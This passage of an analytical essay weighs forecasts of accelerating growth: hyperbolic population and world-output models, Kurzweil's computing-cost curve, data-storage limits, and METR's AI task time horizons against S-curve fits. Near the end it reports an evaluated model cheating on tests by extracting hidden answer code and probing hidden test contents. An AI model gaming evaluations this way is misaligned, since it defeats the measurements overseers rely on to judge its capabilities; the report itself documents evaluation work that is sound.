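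The failure of the population forecast seriously weakens any defence of an extrapolation that rests on physical limits being far away. The forecast closely fitted nearly two thousand years of data and had a plausible mechanism, and Earth still had plenty of room. It failed because growth depended on people's tendency to turn extra income into extra children, and growth itself changed that tendency. Nobody could have learned this from the 24 data points, because no large population had yet been rich enough for long enough.

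But the slowdown since the 1960s is not enough to show that acceleration has ended for good. Birchenall points out that someone in 200 BC who extrapolated the growth of the preceding millennia would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Growth slowed instead, and later accelerated again along a different hyperbola.

### Could AI restore the loop?

Some writers think AI could restore the link between a society's wealth and its number of researchers. Richer societies stopped producing more people, but they could use their wealth to buy more artificial researchers. A company that profits from research will buy more machines as its income grows, even if its employees don't have more children. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this argument in an essay carried by the SSC Podcast (2019). He labelled the essay very speculative and credited most of its good ideas to the AI researcher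 Paul Christiano.

In Kremer's equation, the number of artificial researchers, M, would replace population. Suppose society spends a constant share of its output on them, their price stays the same, and output rises in proportion to the level of technology, A. M then rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of technology is again proportional to its level. This feedback would occur even if the machines never improved, and it would be stronger if AI improved AI.

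The result depends on how much harder new ideas become to find. If the difficulty rises as A^h, the equation becomes

(dA/dt)/A = gM/A^h

and since M is proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(1 − h). Growth is hyperbolic if h is less than 1, exponential if h equals 1, and slower than exponential if h is greater. The machines must also be able to do the whole job. If they do nine tenths of a research project instantly but a person still has to do the rest, the project goes at most ten times faster, and the number of people again limits the number of projects.

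Population data cannot be used to test this, because before AI every researcher had to be born and educated first. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the economist David Roodman instead fitted a model to estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019. The model can produce hyperbolic growth but includes random shocks, so it gives a range of possible futures. In the median case output becomes infinite in 2047, and in most of the simulated paths it does so between the 2030s and the 2070s.

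Roodman read the infinity as a sign that the economic system is unstable, not as a literal prediction. When he added natural resources to the model, collapse became possible as well as explosion. His spread of dates has the same weakness as von Foerster's margin of five and a half years. It reflects the shocks that occur if the equation continues to hold, but not the possibility that the equation stopped holding in the 1960s. Roodman's series is also less independent of the population record than it looks. Estimates of ancient output are mostly population estimates multiplied by a guess at income near subsistence, so for most of the period the two series rise together almost by construction.

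### Vinding's argument from falling growth

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that economic growth is already slowing. The world economy has doubled roughly three times since 1960, but its growth rate fell from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to only about 3% in the 2010s. Vinding says that, on these estimates, three doublings left the economy growing clearly faster than before at every earlier stage of history. For instance, it doubled about three times between 600 BC and 1715, just before the Industrial Revolution.

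Slower population growth explains much of the decline in economic growth, as one reader of his essay replied, but less than half. Between the 1960s and the 2010s, population growth fell by nearly one percentage point and economic growth by about two. Growth in output per person also slowed.

Vinding's second argument starts from computers, which have outperformed people at calculation since about 1950 and later overtook them at many other tasks. If human thinking were the main obstacle to growth, he argues, growth should have been rising as computers removed that obstacle. He concludes that there are many obstacles of similar importance, including energy and manufacturing equipment, and that better software will not remove them all. Energy use and economic output have grown closely together, and a power station still has to be built, however clever its design. He calls each of his observations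 weak evidence alone but thinks they are persuasive together.

They are strong evidence against simply extending Roodman's curve, which needs growth to speed up as the economy expands. They are weaker evidence against the idea that AI could restore the loop. The loop stays open as long as people still have to do part of every research project, so defenders of the idea would expect growth to stay slow until that changes. Vinding considers whether growth will take off once AI masters some crucial set of skills, such as planning or programming. He asks why those skills should matter so much more than the ones computers already have, and suggests that the easiest gains may have come first. One answer is that the last tasks to be automated can matter most, because they delay everything else. But any amount of slow growth is consistent with this answer unless its defenders specify in advance which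 tasks machines must take over and how soon afterwards growth should rise. Growth rates seem a better test of such a forecast than totals, because world population stayed above von Foerster's curve for almost two decades after its growth rate had fallen below the curve's.

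## Computing power per dollar and the world's stock of data

Futurists extrapolate computing power more often than any other series, and it is more directly related to machine intelligence than population or energy flow. Kurzweil's forecasts rest mainly on it. He published a formula for how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy in any year, and it gives about 2023 as the year when that sum would buy the capacity of a human brain.

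### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the computing speed that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays (switches worked by electromagnets), vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits (chips). Moore's law, which concerns the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last of these.

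Kurzweil's data points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth would form a straight line. He estimated that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

He argued that progress speeds up because each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better tools for the next. He called this the law of accelerating returns and applied it to both biology and technology, citing the milestones discussed earlier. He accepted that any one technology follows an S-curve, but argued that another takes over as it nears its ceiling, so overall performance keeps growing exponentially or faster. He expected transistors to stop shrinking no later than 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to become the sixth technology.

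The curve he fitted was

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. This gives one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and 2.5 billion a second in 2000. The doubling time shrinks from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2025. The curve reaches 10^16, Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for a human brain, in 2023. It reaches 10^26, enough for ten billion brains, in about 2049.

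### What the equations assume

Kurzweil explained the mathematics in an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be the computing speed that a unit of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. In the simplest model, speed is proportional to knowledge, and computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed:

V = c₁W

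dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth.

To get faster growth, Kurzweil added money. He assumed that spending on computers, N, grows exponentially as c₃e^(c₄t), and that new knowledge depends on how many machines people buy as well as on how fast they are:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The percentage growth rate of W now rises exponentially, so W grows doubly exponentially:

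W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

He also considered two equations that lead to a singularity. One is the hyperbolic equation, dW/dt = W^a with a greater than 1. The other is dW/dt = C^W with C greater than 1, under which W rises slowly at first and becomes infinite at t = 1/ln C. Kurzweil rejected both, because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because he thought the data fitted a double exponential. He preferred

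dW/dt = W + W ln W

The logarithm represents a network effect. Kurzweil argued that each member of a network of n users gains about log n from it, so the whole network is worth about n log n. If u = ln W, the equation becomes du/dt = 1 + u, so u grows exponentially and W grows doubly exponentially without becoming infinite, as under Ord's similar equation. (The solution printed in the appendix differs from the exact one by a constant factor.) Kurzweil's Singularity is therefore not a mathematical singularity. He wrote in 2001 that growth rates would remain finite and that there would be a break only from the viewpoint of people who could not keep up.

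The equations show which assumptions lead to which curve, but they give little reason to believe the assumptions. Nobody has measured W separately from V, so the claim that they are proportional can't be checked. For most of the twentieth century, human engineers produced the knowledge, and faster computers only helped them. As in Kremer's model with artificial researchers, the result also depends on how much harder new ideas become to find. In Kurzweil's simplest model, growth is slower than exponential if ideas become even slightly harder to find as knowledge grows, as in dW/dt = kW^0.9. The double exponential requires spending to grow without end, but spending on computers cannot exceed the output of the whole economy. Once N levels off, growth becomes ordinary exponential growth.

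### How a chain of S-curves can look exponential

Suppose each new technology has a ceiling 1,000 times higher than the one before, and a new one takes over every 20 years. Since 1,000 is about 2^10, performance doubles every two years on average, even though each technology levels off. If takeovers came every 40 years, the doubling time would be four years. If each interval were shorter than the last by a constant ratio, the overall curve would be hyperbolic, like the one through Modis's milestones. The shape of the overall curve depends on how often new technologies arrive and how much each one raises the ceiling, and knowing that each technology follows an S-curve doesn't tell us either.

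The chain continues only if a better way of computing is physically possible and somebody has developed it far enough to compete when the old one slows. A new technology usually starts out worse than its rival, so it needs buyers or investors who will put up with that for years. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a LessWrong post defending Kurzweil's curve, concedes that a new technology may not arrive. One commenter suggested that when a technology stalls, engineers return to ideas they had dismissed as impractical and find that better materials have made them workable. That may describe past successes, but many impractical ideas stay impractical, and a chart of famous computers leaves those out.

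Five technologies give only four takeovers to generalise from. Integrated circuits, which date from about 1958, are still in use almost seventy years later. Kurzweil's candidates to succeed them included carbon nanotubes, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing, but none has displaced silicon in the chips that AI companies buy.

### The growth rate decade by decade

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus used data on a larger set of machines to test whether progress had been as steady as Kurzweil's chart suggested. He found that productivity in computing grew only about 3% a year before the Second World War, roughly as fast as in the rest of the economy. Progress sped up in about 1944, when electronic computers arrived, and the cost of computing has fallen quickly ever since.

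AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found that the price of the cheapest computing fell at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years between 2011 and 2017, compared with tenfold every four years over the previous 25 years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold each quarter rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

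The table converts these rates into doubling times and sets them beside the formula's value for the middle of each period.

| Period | Measured doubling time (years) | Source | Kurzweil's formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | more than 20 | Nordhaus | 3.2 (in 1920) |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 | Nordhaus | 2.2 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 | Nordhaus | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 | Nordhaus | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 | Nordhaus | 1.5 |
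| 1985–1995 | 0.9 | Nordhaus | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | Nordhaus | 1.2 |
| 2011–2017 | 3.0 to 4.8 | AI Impacts | 1.0 |
| 2023–2025 | 1.7 | Epoch AI | 0.9 |

The formula requires the doubling time to shrink steadily. The measured doubling time fell sharply in the 1940s and has gone up and down since then without a clear trend. Kurzweil's figure of three years for 1910 to 1950 averages several decades of slow improvement with one sudden leap from mechanical to electronic computing. Growth was faster than exponential over the whole century, as he claims, but mainly because of this leap. Since then, rough exponential growth at an uneven rate describes the data better than a double exponential.

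The row for 2011 to 2017 is the least certain, because results for that period depend on which chips one counts. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, an earlier study, found a doubling time of 2.46 years for all graphics processing units (GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once) and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Both are still at least twice the formula's value.

### The end of Dennard scaling

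Part of the slowdown has a known physical cause. A transistor's switching power is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge per volt it takes to switch it), V is now the voltage, and f is how many times it switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink a transistor to 0.7 times its former length and width. Its capacitance and voltage fall by the same factor, and it can switch 1.4 times as often. Its power becomes 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half what it was. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the chip gives off no more heat than before. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, made chips faster and denser without using more power.

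It ended in about 2004, when engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage without too much current leaking through the transistors. At a constant voltage, a smaller transistor uses about as much power as a larger one, so a chip with twice as many transistors would give off twice as much heat. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) reports that clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, stalled, and manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip instead. On standard tests, speed on a single task improved more slowly after 2005, while the number of tasks a chip could complete in a given time kept rising at about the old rate until 2015.

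Microprocessor clock speed, one of the exponential trends in *The Singularity Is Near*, stalled at about the time the book came out. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* lists it among the book's charts and objects that Kurzweil seems to have cherry-picked technologies that fitted his law. A defender could answer that the relevant measure is speed per dollar, which kept growing by other means. Memory prices also fell much more slowly after 2010, though they fell about tenfold every five years over the whole period from 1957 to 2020, according to AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines*.

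The stall in clock speeds slowed AI less than most software, because training a neural network consists largely of multiplications that many cores can do at the same time. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the gains in AI chips to higher transistor counts, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI. Simpler number formats added to these gains. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* explains that formats with fewer bits are less precise but need less storage and computation, and that developers have moved to them over time. This source of growth is near its limit, because going from 32 bits to 8 takes two halvings and only three more are possible before each number has a single bit.

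Whether GPUs count as a new technology depends on the definition. They are integrated circuits, which are Kurzweil's fifth technology, but *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* refers to a "GPU paradigm". If every redesign counts as a new technology, the claim that another will always arrive is almost impossible to refute.

### The forecast for 2023

At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought an average of 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second (calculations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each). At that rate, $1,000 bought about 1.8 × 10^14 calculations per second on 8-bit numbers. Kurzweil's formula gives 5 × 10^16 for 2025, nearly 300 times as many.

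The comparison depends on what counts as a calculation, which Kurzweil did not define precisely. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts 32-bit calculations, which would make the shortfall larger. Using 8-bit numbers favors Kurzweil's projections but is fair, because those after 2000 assumed circuits designed for neural networks that would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary processors. Correcting for inflation since 2001 would narrow the shortfall by less than a factor of two.

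Some chips provide much more computing power per dollar than the average. Google's TPU v6e provides about 4.5 × 10^14 8-bit calculations per second for $1,000, based on Google's own cost rather than a market price. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, cost about $1,600 and could do 6.6 × 10^14 8-bit calculations per second, or 4.1 × 10^14 for $1,000. Both figures are still less than one-twentieth of 10^16. If the average keeps improving by 49% a year, it will reach 10^16 in about 2036, 13 years late.

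*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* predicted that computing would become about ten times cheaper between 2023 and 2030 if growth was exponential, and about 1,000 times cheaper if Kurzweil's curve continued. At a steady rate, performance per dollar would rise 1.9-fold in the first two years under the exponential forecast and 7.2-fold under Kurzweil's. According to Epoch AI, chips bought in 2025 gave about 2.35 times as much performance per dollar as those bought in 2023. This clearly fits the exponential forecast better so far, though progress was uneven. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

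Spending has grown far more than performance per dollar. Sales of the AI chips in Epoch AI's data rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Buyers got about 40 times as much computing power per quarter, because they spent 16 times as much and each dollar bought 2.5 times as much computing power. Kurzweil was right that computing would attract growing resources. But his model also implies that the percentage growth of speed per dollar rises in proportion to spending, whereas speed per dollar has most recently taken longer to double than it did from 1995 to 2006. Spending cannot keep growing at this rate for long either, since two more sixteenfold increases would take it to about half of world economic output.

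### From calculations per second to intelligence

The extrapolation argument also works only if the measure tracks intelligence. Kurzweil called hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition", and in Edge's *The Singularity* he said that whether the software would exist was the more controversial question. He holds that evolution and technology increase order, meaning how well information fits a purpose. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) he notes that a better solution to a problem may be simpler or more complex than the old one. Calculations per second do not measure order, since a computer can do as many running a useless program as running a useful one.

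Kurzweil's threshold is uncertain too. His 2001 estimate for the brain was 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second. The 2005 appendix lowered this to 10^16 for a simulation of what each brain region does, but put a simulation of every connection's detailed behaviour at about 10^19. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought 200 calculations per second was at least ten times too high. Kurzweil had already argued that even errors of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by only a few years. That is true on his curve, which rises from 10^15 to 10^19 in about 12 years, but at 49% a year the same rise takes 23 years.

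The $1,000 limit matters less for when capable AI arrives than for how many people can afford it. At the average price in late 2025, 10^16 8-bit calculations per second cost about $57,000, a trivial sum for an AI company. If intelligence required only hardware with the computing power of a brain, a laboratory could have built a machine as intelligent as a person well before 2023.

One of Kurzweil's software forecasts was more accurate than his hardware forecast. In 2001 he expected computers to read and understand documents on their own in the second decade of the century, after which people could have them read all the world's literature. Language models trained on vast amounts of text did something close to this in the early 2020s, only a few years late. The hardware forecast was off by a factor of tens or hundreds, so the price of computing was a poor guide to when the ability would arrive.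 Larger budgets and better algorithms made up for much of the shortfall in computing power per dollar.

According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of these forecasts, Kurzweil also expects AI to be able to do everything any person can do by 2029, and people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with it. The curve for computing power cannot establish either date without a separate account of how software will improve. Cheaper computing has not reliably accelerated economic growth either. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of computing kept falling rapidly while productivity growth slowed in many countries after the mid-2000s, and they concluded that the main obstacle was organisations' limited ability to use the technology.

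### Digital data and the world's DNA

Another version of the argument extrapolates the amount of data people store. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimates how much information the world could store between 1986 and 2007, on everything from paper and film to hard disks. Stored information grew by 23% a year, doubling about every three years and four months, while the computing capacity of general-purpose computers grew by 58% a year. Digital storage overtook analogue in 2002, according to History of Information's *The Digital Age Begins*, and made up 94% of the total by 2007.

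The world's stock of data in 2007 was 2.4 × 10^21 bits. In a passage reprinted by Mother Jones (2011), the study compares this with roughly 10^23 bits in the DNA of one human adult. The DNA figure counts the same genome about eight trillion times, since a person's genome has about 6.2 billion nucleotides, each worth two bits.

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, extended the comparison to all life. They estimated digital storage in 2014 at 5 × 10^21 bytes, about 500 times the amount needed to store the genome of every living person. They estimated all the DNA in all the cells on Earth at 1.325 × 10^37 bytes, counting four base pairs per byte. They calculated that digital storage would match this in about 110 years if it kept growing by 30% to 38% a year.

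Only the top of that range gives 110 years. Growth of 30% a year gives 135 years, and the 23% that Hilbert and López found for all storage gives about 170. Popular Science's *Nature generates more data than the internet … for now* reports another estimate, in which internet data grows by 26% a year and overtakes the biosphere in about 90 years. The article rightly calls constant growth a "bold assumption", and nobody will be able to check either date for decades.

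Gillings and colleagues see digital information as the start of an evolutionary transition comparable to the origin of DNA or language. They point out that it copies itself almost without error, spreads when people find it useful, and can combine in new ways. These similarities are real, but the total number of bits measures none of them. Every download of a video adds to the total without adding anything new, just as every cell division adds to the world's DNA. Video inflates the total even when nobody copies it. An hour in high definition takes up a few gigabytes, as much as several thousand books of plain text, and a camera fills a disk just as fast filming an empty room as filming a lecture.

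### When bits would outnumber atoms

The physicist Melvin Vopson asked how long such growth could physically last. Vopson (2020), in *The information catastrophe*, started from an IBM estimate that people produce 2.5 × 10^18 bytes of data a day, or 7.3 × 10^21 bits a year. If annual production grows at a rate f and nobody deletes anything, the total after n years is

N = (7.3 × 10^21/f) × ((1 + f)^(n + 1) − 1)

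The Earth contains about 10^50 atoms, so storing 10^50 bits would take the whole planet even if engineers could store a bit in every atom. With growth of 20% a year, N reaches that number after about 345 years, when 1.2^(n + 1) is about 2.7 × 10^27. It takes 157 years at 50% growth, about 1,270 at 5%, and about 6,050 at 1%.

The moment Vopson calls a singularity is only the date when an exponential passes a chosen level, and nothing becomes infinite. The calculation shows that growth in stored data must end, even if the inputs are imprecise. IBM's estimate, which comes from a book published in 2012, may be far too low, but if the true starting figure were 100 times higher, the date at 20% growth would come only 25 years sooner.

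Vopson's arithmetic illustrates the same point. He calculated that if data production grew 20% a year, then in about 285 years writing new data would take all the power the world now uses, even at the Landauer limit. But he wrote 18.5 terawatts as 18.5 × 10^15 watts, which is 1,000 times too high. With the right figure, the answer is about 246 years.

Like the other distant physical limits, this one is no argument against an intelligence explosion this century, and data growth may stop long before reaching it. Vopson notes that growth could level off once the population stops growing and people everywhere have digital technology. Companies may decide much sooner that most of the data they could store is not worth the cost of keeping.

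## The length of tasks AI can complete: exponential or S-curve

Cheap computing and large stores of data help people build AI, but the time horizon comes closer to measuring what AI systems can do. It is the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that it had grown exponentially since 2019. In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's data and concluded that the period of fastest growth was already over.

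### From success rates to a time horizon

METR tests AI systems on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. Some take a person seconds and others more than a day. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR now uses six attempts.

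METR then fits a curve to the results:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Here p is the system's chance of completing a task of length t, h is its time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is 1 and p is 50%. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the system has a 67% chance of completing a 30-minute task (odds of 2 to 1) and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task (odds of 1 to 4). METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which p is 80%, which would be 15 minutes in this example.

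A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The two hours refer to how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The people METR timed also started with no knowledge of the project, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the code.

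*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated many of the horizons. The table gives the results in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, and adds two later systems.

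| System | Released | Old task set | Revised task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 (48–235) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
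| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 720 (300–3,960) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | – | at least 960 |

Over the whole period, the doubling time is 196 days on both sets of tasks. For systems released since 2023, it is 165 days on the old set and 131 on the revised one. For those released since 2024, it is 109 and 89 days, respectively. The choice of tasks noticeably affects the recent estimates, but on both sets recent growth is faster than the long-run average.

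So far the original forecast has been too low. If task length had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, it would have reached about three and a half hours a year later. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at that point was 12 hours.

### A sigmoid with its inflection point in the past

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had considered the same curve and reported that its inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued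 exponential growth plausible.

Their sigmoid nevertheless implies a forecast, because a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. The text of the paper doesn't state the ceiling, but we can estimate it from the reported error. The mean squared error is 27.37 square minutes, so the squared errors total about 411 across the 15 systems, and the curve cannot miss any one system by more than about 20 minutes. On the old task set, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes seven weeks before the inflection date, and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes five weeks after it. The curve's value at the inflection point must therefore be between 74 and 129 minutes, so its ceiling is between about 2.5 and 4.3 hours. If the curve passed between the two measured horizons, the ceiling is 3.1 to 3.6 hours.

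On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, METR published a higher figure: a horizon of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old task set. Ge and colleagues' list does not include this system. The confidence interval for its horizon starts below two hours, so including it would not have refuted the sigmoid, but it would probably have raised the curve's ceiling.

The later results are much harder to reconcile with the curve. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, with a horizon of 16 hours or more. These figures come from the revised task set, on which some systems have longer horizons than on the old one. The largest increase in the table is 55%, for GPT-5, and raising the highest possible ceiling by the same proportion gives 6.7 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 reaches down to five hours,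 so that result alone leaves a little room for doubt. The Mythos Preview result leaves almost none, because the uncertainty is mostly about how far above 16 hours its horizon lies.

The simple sigmoid therefore failed within three months. This shows that an S-curve fitted to these data is at least as fragile as the forecasts Ge and colleagues were criticising. METR gives this fragility as a reason for not using logistic curves. When all the data come from the early part of the curve, small changes in them can produce very different ceilings. The sigmoid's failure doesn't vindicate the exponential, though, because the early data would look much the same under either curve.

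### Minutes or logarithms

METR and Ge et al. reached different conclusions partly because they measured error differently. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge et al. fitted their simple sigmoid by minimising squared error in the horizons themselves, which gives the newest systems most of the influence on the fit.

If a curve misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10%, the error is about 17 minutes, which adds about 300 to the sum of squares. If the same curve gave GPT-4 a horizon of zero, it would miss by 5.4 minutes and add only 29. When the curve is fitted to the natural logarithms of the horizons instead, the error depends on the ratio between the curve and the data. A 10% miss then adds about 0.01 and a tenfold miss about 5.3, whether the horizon is five minutes or five hours.

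A sigmoid can therefore fit very well when error is measured in minutes, even if it gets the early history badly wrong. For example, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 210 minutes, an inflection point on 6 June 2025 and a path through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score gives GPT-4 a horizon of about six seconds, while METR measured more than five minutes. This miss adds very little to the total error. In practice, the five systems released in 2025 determine the shape of the curve, and the six years of earlier data hardly affect it.

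Logarithms also suit the measurement error, which grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. On the old task set, the confidence intervals for both GPT-4 and GPT-5 run from about half the estimate to double it. The simple sigmoid typically misses the estimates by only about five minutes, but the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone is more than five hours wide, so a fit that close mostly reproduces noise.

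Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of task lengths also has a weakness, because it gives a system from 2019 as much influence as one from last month. If growth had begun to slow very recently, a line fitted to seven years of data would barely change. Someone estimating the current growth rate therefore has some reason to give recent systems more weight, but would then need many more of them and more precise measurements.

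Ge and colleagues accept that their comparison of errors is unfair to METR, because METR fitted its line by minimising a different quantity. They also judge every curve on the data used to fit it, as METR did, and suggest checking later which curve forecast best.

### Base ability and reasoning as separate S-curves

Their second model deserves more attention, because it includes a reason for growth to slow. It treats a system's horizon as the product of two abilities:

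h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Base ability, b, comes from training larger networks on more data. Reasoning, r, comes from further training to work through a problem in steps before answering, and counts only for systems that do this. OpenAI released the first such system, o1-preview, in September 2024. Both b and r follow S-curves that rise from 0 to 1, and the two constants set how much each contributes.

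The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, larger networks drove progress until they became too expensive, and then reasoning did. The total looked exponential because a new S-curve started as the old one flattened, as Kurzweil argued for computing hardware. Growth will stop unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives, and Ge and colleagues say these data are not enough to tell whether one will.

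They also prove a general result about the product of a fixed number of equal S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each curve passes its inflection point, and finally levels off. Its percentage growth rate never rises. The doubling time METR measures has shortened, so this idealised version does not match the recent data. The fitted model can match it because reasoning enters partway through and adds a new source of growth.

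The second model's horizon probably levels off at no more than 28 hours on the old task set. At reasoning's inflection point, r is one half, and b is more than one half because it has already passed its own inflection point. From there, the horizon can grow at most fourfold, or about twofold if base ability has nearly levelled off. Ge and colleagues' projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 138 minutes gives roughly seven hours by then, and four times that is 28 hours.

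Mythos Preview's result is compatible with that, but a reliable horizon of 50 hours on the revised set would be very hard to explain. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a recent estimate that comes close, from Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who puts the best available systems at 30 to 40 hours. But Todd extrapolated this figure from Anthropic's internal index of ability, so it assumes that the old relation between the index and task length still holds.

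### Too few long tasks, and a system that cheats

The failure of one S-curve is weaker evidence because METR can't measure the newest systems well. To estimate a system's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the system completes and some that it fails, and it is running out of tasks that the newest systems fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those and used estimates for the other 26. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

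The interval for the length of tasks Claude Opus 4.6 can complete runs from 5 to 66 hours. The top is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or 16 months of growth if the length doubles every 131 days. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

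Cheating also makes time horizons harder to estimate. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. The model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer in one task, and in others it submitted programs designed to reveal the contents of hidden tests. Its estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats these attempts, and METR does not consider any of the estimates a reliable measure of its capabilities. Depending on the estimate used, growth could appear to have stalled after Mythos Preview, consistent with an S-curve, or to be faster than exponential.

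### Equal multiples, unequal difficulty

Exponential growth in task length is evidence of steady progress only if each doubling represents a similar gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's equation assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, using a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together.

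Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, the relation between task length and difficulty was close to a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase and covers the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by dividing the tasks into five groups and predicting success on each group from the other four. Their method was more accurate on all 12 measures than the version of METR's equation they used for comparison, with the largest gains for systems whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes.

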